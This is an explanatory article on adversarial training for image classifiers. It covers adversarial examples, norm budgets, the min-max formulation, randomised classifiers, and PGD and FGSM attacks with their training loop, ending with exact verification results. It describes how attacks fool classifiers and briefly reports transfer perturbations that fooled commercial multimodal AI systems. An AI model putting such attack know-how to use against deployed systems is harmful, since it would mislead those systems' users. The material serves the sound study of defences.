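# Adversarial training as a min-max problem: iterative attacks, the accuracy trade-off and trajectory forecasting

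## What are adversarial examples, and how is an attacker described?

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to mislead by training it on inputs that an attack has altered to make it fail, called adversarial examples. A typical one is a photograph with pixel changes so small that a person sees the same picture, but the network assigns it to the wrong category. Mathematically, the method is a min-max problem, in which an inner step searches for the most damaging change to each input and an outer step adjusts the network to reduce the damage. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers and have since applied it to models that forecast the paths of vehicles and pedestrians.

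### Parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. Most parameters are weights, which multiply values as they pass from one layer of the network to the next. An image classifier takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each category. Its prediction is the category with the highest score.

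The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the network's answer is on the input x, and it falls as the network gives the correct label y a higher score. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over the training data, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the empirical risk. The aim is to also lower the average loss over new data, which Zhao calls the population risk.

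The gradient of the loss with respect to θ is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter grows. Taken together the entries point in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the other way:

θ ← θ − η ∇θ L(θ, x, y)

Here η is a small step size. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, because computing it over the whole training set would take far too long.

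The same software can differentiate the loss with respect to the input x instead of the parameters θ. This gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up slightly. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), compares the two uses. Training changes θ to lower the loss, while an attack holds θ fixed and changes x to raise it. The gradient calculation used to train a network therefore also makes it easy to attack, at least for someone who has a copy of the network.

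### The discovery

Attempts to fool learned classifiers predate deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early cases to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to construct inputs that fool classifiers. One group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and showed that deep image classifiers were vulnerable to them.

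Their procedure searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network output a label they chose. It succeeded for every network and image they tried. They took a random selection of pictures that AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, had labeled correctly, and made it label them "ostrich" by changing each pixel value by an average of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

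On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that a network could withstand random noise but fail on much smaller adversarial changes. For one small network, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of them. Harmful directions are rare, so random sampling almost never finds one, but a search guided by the loss finds one quickly. The group also tested examples made for one model on other models. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87% depending on the pair, and some examples caused errors even in networks trained on entirely different images.

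Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that a linear model is enough to explain why tiny changes matter so much. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and the attacker may change each value by at most ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each change then raises the score slightly, and together they raise it by ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

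A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. With an average weight of 0.01 and a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), the attacker can move the score by 0.96. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the effects would cancel, and for weights of equal size the score would typically move by about 0.017. The ratio between the two movements grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so larger images favour the attacker.

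Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They supported this with an attack that needs little computation because it takes a single step along the sign of the input gradient. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attack gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. This is good evidence that linearity contributes to the vulnerability, but whether it is the main cause remains disputed. Theorists have since looked for more general reasons, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states one such result in its title.

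Szegedy and colleagues discovered adversarial examples and, in the same work, trained networks on them. They kept a pool of these examples, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. A small digit classifier trained this way had a test error below 1.2% on ordinary images, against 1.6% for a network of the same size with only a standard penalty on large weights. They wanted to improve accuracy in general, but their search for adversarial examples was too slow for wide use. The one-step attack was fast enough to make such training practical. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the examples it produced, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. The 17.9% should be treated with some caution because it was measured with the same one-step attack that supplied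 the training examples.

### What the attacker may change

A claim that a network is robust is meaningful only for a specified attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every proposed defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to produce any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack, as in the ostrich example).

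The perturbation set Δ describes the attacker's capabilities. It contains every perturbation δ, or list of changes, that the attacker may add to the input x, so that the network receives x + δ. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, counts an attack as successful if δ lies in Δ and the network gives its highest score on x + δ to a label other than the correct label y. For the test to be fair, no δ in Δ should change what the image shows.

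Most work defines the set of allowed changes by a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, and a budget ε, which is the largest size allowed. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose an image has three grey pixels with brightness (120, 64, 200) on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One attacker changes it to (128, 56, 203), so δ = (8, −8, 3). The ℓ∞ norm of this δ is 8, and its ℓ2 norm is √(64 + 64 + 9), or about 11.7. Another attacker changes only the first pixel, producing (131, 64, 200), so δ = (11, 0, 0) and both norms equal 11. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 allows only the first perturbation, while an ℓ2 budget of 11 allows only the second. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every pixel a little, while under an ℓ2 budget,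 the attacker must choose between small changes to many pixels and large changes to a few.

The most common budget in the literature is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The attacker may raise or lower each red, green and blue value of each pixel by at most 8 of the 255 steps, roughly 3% of the full range. Some authors keep pixels on the 0-to-255 scale and write the same budget as ε = 8. Values must also stay within the range of the image format, so a value of 250 can rise only to 255.

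Croce and colleagues use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten categories, and a tighter 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger. Their ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker who spreads that evenly over all 3,072 values in an image moves each by only 2.3 steps out of 255, while one who changes a single value can move it by half the range. Robustness under the ℓ2 budget is therefore a different property from robustness under the 8/255 budget, even on the same images.

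A budget can also be too large to give a meaningful test of a classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

Norms only crudely approximate what real attackers can do. Someone disguising malicious software, for example, does not care how many bytes change as long as the program still works. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based threat model "highly limited" but defend it, arguing that a network that fails against such small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. However, a network that withstands these small changes may still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

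Studying the worst case is useful even where nobody is attacking, because a deliberate search may find faults that random testing misses. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. The same ideas apply to a model that forecasts the path of a car or a pedestrian, where the input is a list of recent positions instead of pixels. The perturbation shifts those positions, and the budget is a distance in metres.

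### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs to the network and observe its outputs. NIST separates black-box attacks in which the attacker sees the network's confidence scores from harder ones in which the attacker sees only the final label. It calls attacks between white-box and black-box "gray-box", such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

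A transfer attack is built without any contact with the target. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute network (the surrogate), runs a white-box attack on it, and passes the result to the target (the victim) in the hope that it fails too. How well this works varies widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many such attacks under one protocol, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. A plain attack of ten small gradient steps caused errors on 99.6% of images in the surrogate. It caused errors on 36.5% in VGG-16, a network of broadly similar design, and on 7.5% in a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different.

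An attack called GRA, designed to transfer, reached 84.6% and 46.3% on the same two victim models, so the 7.5% should not be taken as reassurance. Large models are still vulnerable too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built image perturbations on freely available models and tried them on ten commercial systems that handle both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average.

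Researchers studying defences nevertheless usually assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. A network that withstands attackers with full knowledge of it will also withstand those who know less, but the reverse is not always true.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

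Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attack with a stated method and budget has altered them. Clean error and robust error are the corresponding shares of mistakes. Against an ideal attacker, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker may leave any input unchanged, and it cannot rise as the budget grows.

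The words "stated attack" matter as much as the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Network that supplies the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| One full-size step | The tested network | 56.1% |
| 7 small steps | The tested network | 50.0% |
| 20 small steps | The tested network | 45.8% |
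| 7 small steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 small steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Every row uses the same network and budget, but the measured robust accuracy ranges from 45.8% to 86.0% depending on the attack. Someone who tested only with the weakest transfer attack would conclude that the problem was nearly solved. A robust accuracy figure can be interpreted only with its attack and budget, and two figures are comparable only when both match.

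The lowest figure in the table, 45.8%, is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, which is the share of inputs for which no perturbation in the allowed set causes an error. Croce and colleagues note that computing this share exactly is intractable in general. An attack that fails on an image may have missed a perturbation that a better search would find, so a stronger attack could lower the figure.

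## What does the min-max formulation ask for, and what does it guarantee?

Robust accuracy describes a network after training. To train for it, one needs a quantity that gradient descent can lower. Mądry and colleagues gave that quantity the form most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss on an altered input, and S is the perturbation set, written Δ above. For each example, the inner maximisation finds the perturbation δ in S that makes the loss largest. The expectation E averages this worst loss over examples (x, y) drawn from the data distribution, which gives the adversarial loss. The outer minimisation finds the parameters θ that make the adversarial loss as small as possible.

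Ordinary training minimises E [ L(θ, x, y) ]. This is the same problem with a set S that contains only δ = 0.

The maximum is inside the average, so each example gets its own perturbation. It is also inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses δ after seeing θ, as in a white-box attack. The label y stays fixed.

The expectation cannot be computed exactly because nobody has access to the full data distribution. *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis* (Gu and Guo, 2021) therefore replaces it with an average over N training examples, each with its own perturbation.

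### A case with an exact answer

The inner maximum usually can't be computed exactly for a deep network, but for a linear classifier it takes a few lines of algebra. A linear classifier with weights w multiplies each input value by its weight and adds the results to get w·x. It predicts the label +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. If y is the true label, the margin y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is cross-entropy for two classes, and it falls as the margin grows. The attacker therefore maximizes the loss by minimizing the margin.

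Adding δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ). As with the weighted sum of pixel values above, the best attack under an ℓ∞ budget moves every input value by the full ε, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, so δ = −ε y sign(w). The margin then falls by exactly ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^(−(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁)))

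For w = (2, −1), x = (0.5, 0.2) and y = +1, the margin is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, and ‖w‖₁ is 3.

| Budget ε | Worst allowed input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | (0.2, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.74 |

The predicted label flips once ε passes 0.8/3, or about 0.267.

The outer minimisation can change the weights. With w = (1.6, 0), the margin on the unaltered input is still 0.8, so the ordinary loss on this example doesn't change. But ‖w‖₁ is now 1.6, so at ε = 0.3 the margin is 0.32 and the worst-case loss is 0.55 instead of 0.74. The predicted label stays the same for budgets up to 0.5. For a given margin, adversarial training therefore favours a smaller sum of absolute weights. This resembles the usual penalty on large weights, except that the term is inside the loss, so it has little effect on examples whose margin is already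 large.

The penalty depends on the norm. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, give the worst perturbation direction against a linear classifier for a general norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, this direction points straight at the decision boundary, the line where the prediction changes. A perturbation of size ε in that direction reduces the margin by ε‖w‖₂. For the weights (2, −1), the label flips when ε reaches about 0.358.

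### From Wald to neural networks

Planning for the worst case is much older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulas to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied in the 1930s and 1940s how to choose the statistical procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss over all possible states of the world. Robust optimisation, the subject of a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, applies the same principle to decisions with uncertain data. A planner who knows only that certain costs or loads lie in a given set picks the decision that does best under the worst values in that set. In adversarial training, the perturbation set replaces the uncertain costs, and the network's parameters replace the decision.

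In 2015, Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues separately formulated neural network training as a min-max problem. The inner problem looked intractable, so they replaced the loss near x with a linear approximation. This reduces any network to the linear case above, with the input gradient in place of the weights. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation for this approximation is ε times the sign of the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

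Mądry and colleagues returned to the full inner problem and searched for its maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps. They reported that the search worked well enough to use in training. They also used the formula to connect research on attacks and defences, treating every attack as an attempt at the inner maximisation and adversarial training as an attempt at the outer minimisation.

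Sinha and colleagues (2018) proposed a distributional version. As Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) explain in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, it limits the attacker globally instead of point by point. The attacker may change the data distribution as long as it stays within a set Wasserstein distance of the original. In its simplest form, this distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. With ten inputs and a limit of 0.03 on average movement, the attacker can leave nine alone and move the tenth by 0.3, which is enough to flip the label in the example above, whereas a limit of 0.03 on each input would prevent the flip.

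### What a low adversarial loss rules out

The formula is appealing because it covers attacks nobody has invented yet. If the largest loss over S is small for a given input, the loss is small for every perturbation in S, however an attacker finds it.

When a network gives its highest score to a wrong label, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If some allowed perturbation causes an error on a share p of inputs, the average adversarial loss is therefore at least 0.69p. An adversarial loss of 0.07 means that at most about 10% of inputs are vulnerable. This argument gives no guarantee if training leaves the loss above 0.69. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was wrong on 54.2% of test images under a 20-step attack, so its average adversarial loss on the test set must have been at least 0.38.

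The guarantee also applies only to the true adversarial loss. An attack gives only a lower bound on this loss, just as it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the linear example with ε = 0.3, an attacker who lowers both input values by 0.3 gets a margin of 0.5 and concludes that the classifier is safe, although lowering one value and raising the other would have flipped the label. Training with a poor attack can therefore reduce the measured loss while the true maximum stays high. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out isolated perturbations with a much larger loss than PGD finds.

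The guarantee also does not extend beyond S. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, the example keeps a margin of at least 0.2 and is provably safe. An attacker who exceeds that budget by lowering only the first value, by 0.45, reduces the margin to −0.1. For images, Mądry and colleagues call more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity than the ℓ∞ norm an important direction for future research.

A network can be safe around every training image and still fail around an image it has never seen. In theory, the amount of data needed to rule this out depends heavily on the number of input values, d. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the best robust classifier and the best ordinary one. To extend the bound to finite data, the proof requires a number of samples that grows like (1/ε) to the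 power Cd, with C between 1.5 and 3. Leaving out constant factors, ε = 0.1 and C = 2 give 10,000 samples for two input values and 10²⁰ for ten. This is a sufficient condition in a worst-case proof, and real images have far more structure than the proof assumes. Still, no theorem of this kind comes close to covering an image classifier with thousands of input values.

### Why "saddle point" is a loose name

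Mądry and colleagues call their formula a saddle point problem, as do many later papers. Strictly, a saddle point, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices, one for each player in a game, from which neither player can gain by changing course alone. Here it would be a network and an attack, each the best possible response to the other. A solution to the min-max problem only has to be the network that does best against an attacker who responds to it, and it need not be the best network against any fixed attack.

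A saddle point requires the min-max and max-min problems to have the same value, so it can exist only if the order of play doesn't matter. In the min-max problem, the designer fixes a network and the attacker responds. In the max-min problem, which Pinot and colleagues relate to transfer attacks, the attacker commits to a perturbation for every input and the designer then trains the best network against it. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the max-min value is at most the min-max value.

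By Sion's minimax theorem (1958), the min-max and max-min values are equal if the loss is convex (curved upwards, like a bowl) in the minimising player's choice and concave (curved downwards, like a dome) in the maximising player's, with some technical conditions on the sets they choose from. *Convergences for Minimax Optimization Problems over Infinite-Dimensional Spaces* (Furuya, Okuda and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to a different family of problems, generative adversarial networks, where a second network judges the output of the first. In adversarial training, the loss of a deep network is in general neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, so the theorem does not apply.

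*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, by Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), uses a small game to show how the order of play can matter. Inputs are points on a line. Half of the data sit at 0 with the label −1, while a quarter sit at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with the label +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The designer chooses between classifier A, which predicts +1 only to the left of −0.5, and classifier B, which predicts +1 only to the right of 0.5.

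Under attack, either classifier alone is wrong every time. Against A, the attacker moves the points at 0 to −1 and the points at −1 to 0, while A already misclassifies the points at 1. The designer can do better by tossing a coin between A and B for each input and hiding the result from the attacker. Moving a point from 0 to either side fools only one classifier, so attacks on that half of the data succeed half the time, and the total error falls from 100% to 75%. If the attacker has to commit first, it can also guarantee an error of 75% by tossing a coin between left and right, whichever classifier the designer then picks. The order of play therefore no longer matters, and the two coin tosses form a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random.

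The coin toss is better than A and B, but the game doesn't show that randomizing beats every deterministic classifier, because a third classifier that always answers −1 would be wrong only 50% of the time.

### Does choosing at random make a classifier more robust?

Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for problems with two classes, no equilibrium exists between a deterministic classifier and a deterministic attacker, and that a random mixture of two classifiers can improve on any single one. Their attacker incurs a small penalty for each change, based on either the number of points moved or the distance moved. It therefore disturbs only inputs near the decision boundary and pushes them onto it or just across. The classifier's designer responds best by switching the prediction in the strip beside the boundary. The original attack is then no longer the best one, so the attacker changes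 it, and the two sides keep adjusting without reaching an equilibrium.

This proof depends on the attacker's penalty, which the standard min-max problem does not include. Pinot and colleagues give an example without the penalty in which an equilibrium exists. If each class follows a bell curve and the attacker shifts every point as far as possible towards the boundary, the best boundary stays where it was, and neither side gains by changing. They regard this equilibrium as pathological, since an attacker would have to alter every image a camera might ever record, but it shows that their theorem does not carry over to the standard problem.

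Pydi and Jog replied in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) that deterministic players can get as close to an equilibrium as they like when the attacker is the standard one, there are two classes, and the classifier can take any form. Frank and Niles-Weed proved a related theorem in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) for the losses that training uses in place of the error rate.

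Meunier and colleagues allowed both sides to randomise and found that the min-max and max-min values are then equal for any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, so approximate equilibria exist for all such losses. An exact equilibrium exists if the parameters also range over a closed and bounded set and the loss varies continuously with them. They also proved that the two values are equal without a randomised classifier when the loss is convex in the parameters, as it is for the linear classifier above but not for deep networks.

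*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) reconciles these apparently conflicting results. It shows that with two classes, every randomised classifier has a deterministic counterpart that is at least as robust. The counterpart predicts class 1 whenever the randomised classifier's probability of predicting class 1 exceeds a suitable threshold. Randomness can therefore help only when the designer has to choose from a restricted family of classifiers that lacks this counterpart.

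Their example uses four points, one with probability 1/2 and three with probability 1/6 each. No linear classifier has an error below 1/3 under attack, but an equal mixture of two linear classifiers reaches 1/4. The gain comes from inputs on which the attacker can fool either classifier but cannot fool both with the same perturbation. Thresholding the mixture gives two deterministic rules, one that predicts class 1 if either classifier does and one that predicts class 1 only if both do. At least one of these rules must have an error of at most 1/4. Since a deterministic rule's error here is a multiple of 1/6, that rule's error is at most 1/6. The rule is not linear, so it was not in the original family.

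With more than two classes, the equivalence no longer holds. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, place five equally likely points in a ring, each in its own class. The attacker can move any two neighbouring points to the same spot. A deterministic classifier gives one answer at that spot, so it cannot protect both neighbours. It can therefore protect at most two of the five points, and its lowest possible error is 3/5. A randomised classifier can give each neighbour's label half the time at the shared spots, which protects every point with probability 1/2 and lowers the error to 1/2. The gap is only 1/10 here, but the same paper constructs data for which it approaches 1/2. No deterministic network, however large, could close such a gap. These constructions do not show whether real image data contain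 many such arrangements.

The case for randomness is weaker in experiments. Pinot and colleagues trained a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10 and measured a robust accuracy of 55% against PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 42% for one adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag showed that the attack was flawed because it followed the gradient of the two networks' average loss, which can point between the directions that would fool each network. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 1, and one classifier fails when an input moves 0.9 to the right and the other when it moves 0.9 up. The averaged gradient points diagonally, and a diagonal step of length 1 moves the input only 0.71 in each direction, so it fools neither classifier, although a step of the same length straight to the right would fool one of them.

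Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that goes through the mixture's members in turn and keeps each change that does not raise the overall accuracy. Across five network designs, this attack reduced the mixtures' robust accuracy below that of a single adversarially trained network, so the 13-point gain had come from a weak inner maximisation.

Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) that a random mixture of classifiers is never less robust than its worst member, whereas a classifier that averages its members' scores can be less robust than all of them. But all these results measure the error on a single try, and an attacker who can submit the same altered input repeatedly needs only one success. If the mixture is wrong on that input half the time, ten independent tries have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one error.

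## How does projected gradient descent find attacks, and why train against it?

The randomised mixtures above looked robust because the attack on them was weak. Training needs a strong attack too, but the inner maximisation has to run on every batch of training examples, so it can't take long. Projected gradient descent became the usual compromise. It replaces the single large step of the fast gradient sign method with many small steps, recomputing the gradient before each one.

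### From one step to many

FGSM sets the perturbation to

δ = ε sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x.
2. Replace each entry by its sign: +1, −1, or 0 if the entry is zero.
3. Multiply by the budget ε and add the result to x.

PGD repeats the update

δ ← Π[ δ + α sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)) ]

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the perturbation set to the nearest point inside it.

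1. Choose a random starting δ inside the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input, x + δ.
3. Replace each entry by its sign.
4. Multiply by α and add the result to δ.
5. Project. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this means cutting every entry above ε back to ε and raising every entry below −ε to −ε. Pixel values also have to stay within the range of the image format.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.

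If the maximum change ε is 8 brightness levels, the step size α is 2 and a pixel has already changed by 7, a step upwards brings the change to 9 and the projection returns it to 8. The method is called "descent" by convention, but the attack increases the loss, which is the same as decreasing its negative.

An example with one input value shows why small steps matter. Suppose the loss is 1 − (δ − 0.4)² and the budget is ε = 1. At δ = 0 the loss is 0.84 and its slope is positive, so FGSM jumps to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.64, lower than with no perturbation. PGD with α = 0.2 starts from the same point and moves to δ = 0.2, where the loss is 0.96 and the slope is still positive. Its second step reaches the maximum loss of 1 at δ = 0.4. If the peak were at δ = 1.3 instead, the loss would rise all the way to the edge of the allowed set, and FGSM would find the best allowed perturbation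 in one step. More generally, one large step works when the loss is close to linear across the whole set.

A fixed step size can also keep PGD from settling on a peak after a random start. From δ = 0.1, steps of 0.2 lead to 0.3, then 0.5, then back to 0.3, and PGD keeps alternating between those two points. The loss at both is 0.99, only slightly below the peak in this example.

Mądry and colleagues used the sign of the gradient instead of the gradient itself because it made the step size easier to set. Gradients vary widely in size between images and between networks, but a sign step always moves each pixel by α. Under an ℓ2 budget, the usual step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α.

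Taking only the sign of the gradient discards the relative sizes of its entries. If the gradient is (3, 0.001), a sign step moves both values equally, although almost all of the increase in the loss comes from the first. Tao, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Step-size*, show that a sign step is equivalent to a gradient step in which each entry has its own step size, computed from the current gradient alone. They point out that nobody knows whether this rule converges, even on a loss with a single smooth peak. The endless alternation between 0.3 and 0.5 is a small example of sign steps failing to converge.

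### The training loop

Adversarial training puts this search inside the ordinary loop of stochastic gradient descent:

```
for each pass through the training data:
    for each batch of examples (x, y):

        # inner maximisation: θ stays fixed
        δ ← random point in the perturbation set, one per example
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to x
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
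            δ ← project δ onto the perturbation set

        # outer minimisation: δ stays fixed
        h ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ,
            averaged over the batch
        θ ← θ − η · h
```

The network trains on x + δ in place of x, with the original label. With K attack steps, each update takes K + 1 gradient computations instead of the one in ordinary training, so seven steps require roughly eight times as much computation. The outer step treats δ as a constant, although the best δ depends on θ, so it may not lower the adversarial loss.

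Mądry and colleagues ran the attack only once per example in each batch. Restarting it from several points would multiply the computation, and they saw no benefit because each example gets a new random start on the next pass through the data.

The method has changed little. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still uses PGD as its training attack on images, with ten steps of 2/255 under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of the same size.

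### The loss inside the perturbation set

PGD only moves toward higher loss, so it stops at the first local maximum it reaches. If some local maxima were much higher than others, the result would depend heavily on the starting point, and one run per example would estimate the inner maximum poorly. Mądry and colleagues tested whether this happens on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each of five test examples, they started PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set and ran it until the loss stopped rising.

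The runs ended at many different perturbations. These were about as far apart as random points in the set, and the angles between them were close to 90°, as is typical of unrelated directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The loss dipped along the straight line from one endpoint to another, so the endpoints were separate peaks. Yet for each example, the final losses fell in a narrow band with no extreme outliers. This band was much lower for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones.

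This is the main reason to think a single PGD run is good enough for training. If nearly every run ends at a similar loss, it hardly matters which peak a run finds. The study also found adversarial perturbations that point partly against the gradient at the unaltered image. FGSM can't produce these because it never moves a pixel against that gradient.

### The first-order adversary and its gap

Mądry and colleagues defined a first-order adversary as an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. Since PGD runs from all over the set reach about the same loss, they conjectured that no other first-order attack would find a much higher one. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand every first-order attack, as well as most black-box attacks. Resistance to first-order attacks would cover most of what attackers can do in practice, because almost all large-scale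 optimisation in machine learning uses gradients. Mądry and colleagues compared the idea to cryptography, where a system has to resist only attackers with limited computing time.

They supported the conjecture by testing their trained networks with other attacks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 46.8% under an attack with a different loss function, proposed by Carlini and Wagner, slightly above the 45.8% under the original PGD attack. However, Mądry and colleagues also used PGD to optimise that other loss, so the comparison tests the choice of loss but provides very little evidence about other ways of searching.

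The argument is weakest where it infers that no higher peak exists because PGD finds none. Mądry's talk *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens* lists this as the key caveat. The 2017 version of the paper by Mądry and colleagues describes a guarantee against "any adversary", but the 2018 conference version refers to "a well-defined class of adversaries".

PGD reaches a peak only if it starts in the region from which the climb leads there, so even 100,000 random starts can miss many peaks. If a peak's region fills one millionth of the perturbation set, that many starts have a 90% chance of missing it. A region that small can still be wide in every dimension. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a box that covers 99% of the allowed range of each value fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the set.

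For small networks, it is possible to check directly. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, studied networks built from units that either pass their input on or output zero. Once one fixes which units are on, such a network is linear. Their solver treats each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable and rules out combinations until it either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. They compared its results with those of PGD on several networks. On five MNIST networks, the solver settled every one of the 10,000 test images:

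| Training method | Budget ε | Error under PGD | Exact robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% |
| Provable bound on the loss | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% |

On the PGD-trained network, PGD missed 71 of the 974 vulnerable images (about 7%). At the largest budget it missed 20%. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was most likely to fail when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget, probably because fewer starting points then lead to an adversarial example. They warned that someone could exploit this by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie near the edge, so that it looks robust under PGD.

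A stronger PGD attack might have found some of the missing examples, but PGD can miss others even with many steps and restarts. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes one such case, an image of a handwritten eight with a perturbation budget of 0.1. PGD failed to change the predicted label in 200 steps with ten random restarts, while an exact solver found an allowed perturbation that changed the prediction to a two. The perturbations that changed the prediction were in a corner of the allowed set. Over much of the set, the gradient pointed elsewhere, and fixed-size steps tended to bounce between the edges without landing in the corner.

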